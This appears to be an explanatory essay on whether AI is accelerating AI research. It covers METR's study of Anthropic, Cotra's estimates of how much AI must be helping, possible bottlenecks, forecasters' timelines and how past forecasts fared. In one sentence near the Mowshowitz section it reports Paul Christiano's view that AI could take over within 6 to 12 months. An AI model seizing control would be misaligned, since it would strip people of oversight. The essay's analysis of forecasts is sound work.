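Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted it, as its agreement with METR allowed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.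 METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the study also found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, but they also described early signs that autonomous contributions could become important soon. If METR is right, AI can double the pace of research well before it can do the research alone.

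Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions once AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. The company said in August that it had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

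### Why twice as fast could mean much faster

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping.

Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power would require algorithmic progress to triple, from one unit to three. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

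Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a standard simple model where labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, doubling algorithmic progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that this help must be equivalent to giving each researcher about ten working days for every day that passes.

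Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack, and people are not very good at judging how long their work would have taken without help. It is encouraging that the two figures agree, but this is weak evidence for either.

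Cotra's result is also sensitive to its starting point. If AI has made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, the same method requires algorithmic progress to rise 1.6-fold and labour about 2.6-fold. A fairly modest disagreement about METR's estimate therefore leads to a fourfold difference in the estimate of how much AI helps researchers.

If AI's help is about tenfold and still growing, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last. Cotra says a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires AI's help to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find, which METR's study does not establish. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and are not confident in their assessment.

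### What could slow it down

Scaling up reinforcement learning gets expensive once it takes up a large share of the computing budget. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, of which $1 million goes to reinforcement learning. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, to $109 million. A second tenfold increase raises it to $199 million, and a third to about $1.1 billion. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Companies don't publish enough figures to show how close they are to this point.

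Toby Ord makes a related argument about running models instead of training them. He thinks much of the recent improvement came from letting models use more computing power on each task, and that developers can't keep multiplying that either. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards.

Judgment tasks could be a longer-lasting obstacle because they provide little feedback for training. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's study of Anthropic has the same limitation. If people still have to choose which experiments are worth running, their decisions will limit the pace however fast the agents become, as in Gwern's point about slow steps.

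Cost also limits how fast the use of agents can grow. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Another year of growth at that rate would bring that to about $780,000 a day, so growth has to slow unless prices fall steeply. Electricity is a more distant limit. The largest data centres use as much power as a city, and building power stations and grid connections can take years. If METR is right about the next 12 months, shortages of computing power are unlikely to stop progress in 2027, but they could matter more to forecasts for 2029 or 2030.

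Companies can also choose to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR nevertheless found that Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the old pace in October, when it was preparing to go public.

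A two-month pause pushes a forecast back by about two months if progress resumes at its former speed. If the doubling time returned from 3.6 months to 7 months, the working-year horizon would arrive about 20 months later. Occasional pauses after an incident therefore affect these forecasts much less than a lasting limit on how quickly companies train new models.

### What forecasters expect

The most aggressive well-documented forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65%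 chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

METR's report was the largest single influence on this forecast. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, progress has been about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Under the project's most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. When the team kept only the simulated futures consistent with a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of researchers' productivity, research judgment and the share of work that Anthropic automates gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

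Several of these methods depend on the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and his co-authors published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and had not worked out why their previous model was wrong.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks progress is on course to become very rapid and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

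OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision, which makes the target less demanding than it sounds. OpenAI's claim that it met its previous target, an AI research intern, is based on its own measurements.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, expects it in 2047.

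| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Under 50% chance in 2027 |
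| OpenAI | September | AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread, but not the gap between 2027 and 2050. Automating all white-collar work is at least as demanding as the institute's milestone, yet Lifland and his colleagues expect it decades sooner. They think once AI can do AI research, it will quickly develop the abilities it still lacks. Someone who doubts this, or who thinks good judgment will take many years of experience in each profession, will give a much later date from the same benchmark results.

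The survey also came before METR's study and the strongest models of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. 2050 therefore looks late, though 2027 could still be too early.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate, or speed up sharply if AI starts to accelerate AI research. This range of outcomes is less useful for planning than a precise year, but easier to defend.

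### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of 2026. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

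In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Within weeks, Cotra decided that her January forecast was much too low and guessed that agents' time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is near the top of her January range and well below her later guess. The comparison is imperfect because the November tasks differ from the ones she had in mind, but she seems to have been too cautious in January and then to have overcorrected.

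The record of *AI 2027* is similarly mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. According to Second Thoughts, they estimated that the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted, while AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of its predicted level and later exceeded it. After METR's study, the same team estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown that abruptly, the earlier estimate may have been too low, or the new one may be too high.

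The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, largely because the team expected AI to speed up research less before then. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved the date earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028.

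One reason was that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, even if agents improve no faster. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of METR's report on one company. A date that can move three years in a day is a poor basis for a plan that works only if the date is right, even though it is sensible to change a forecast when new evidence arrives.
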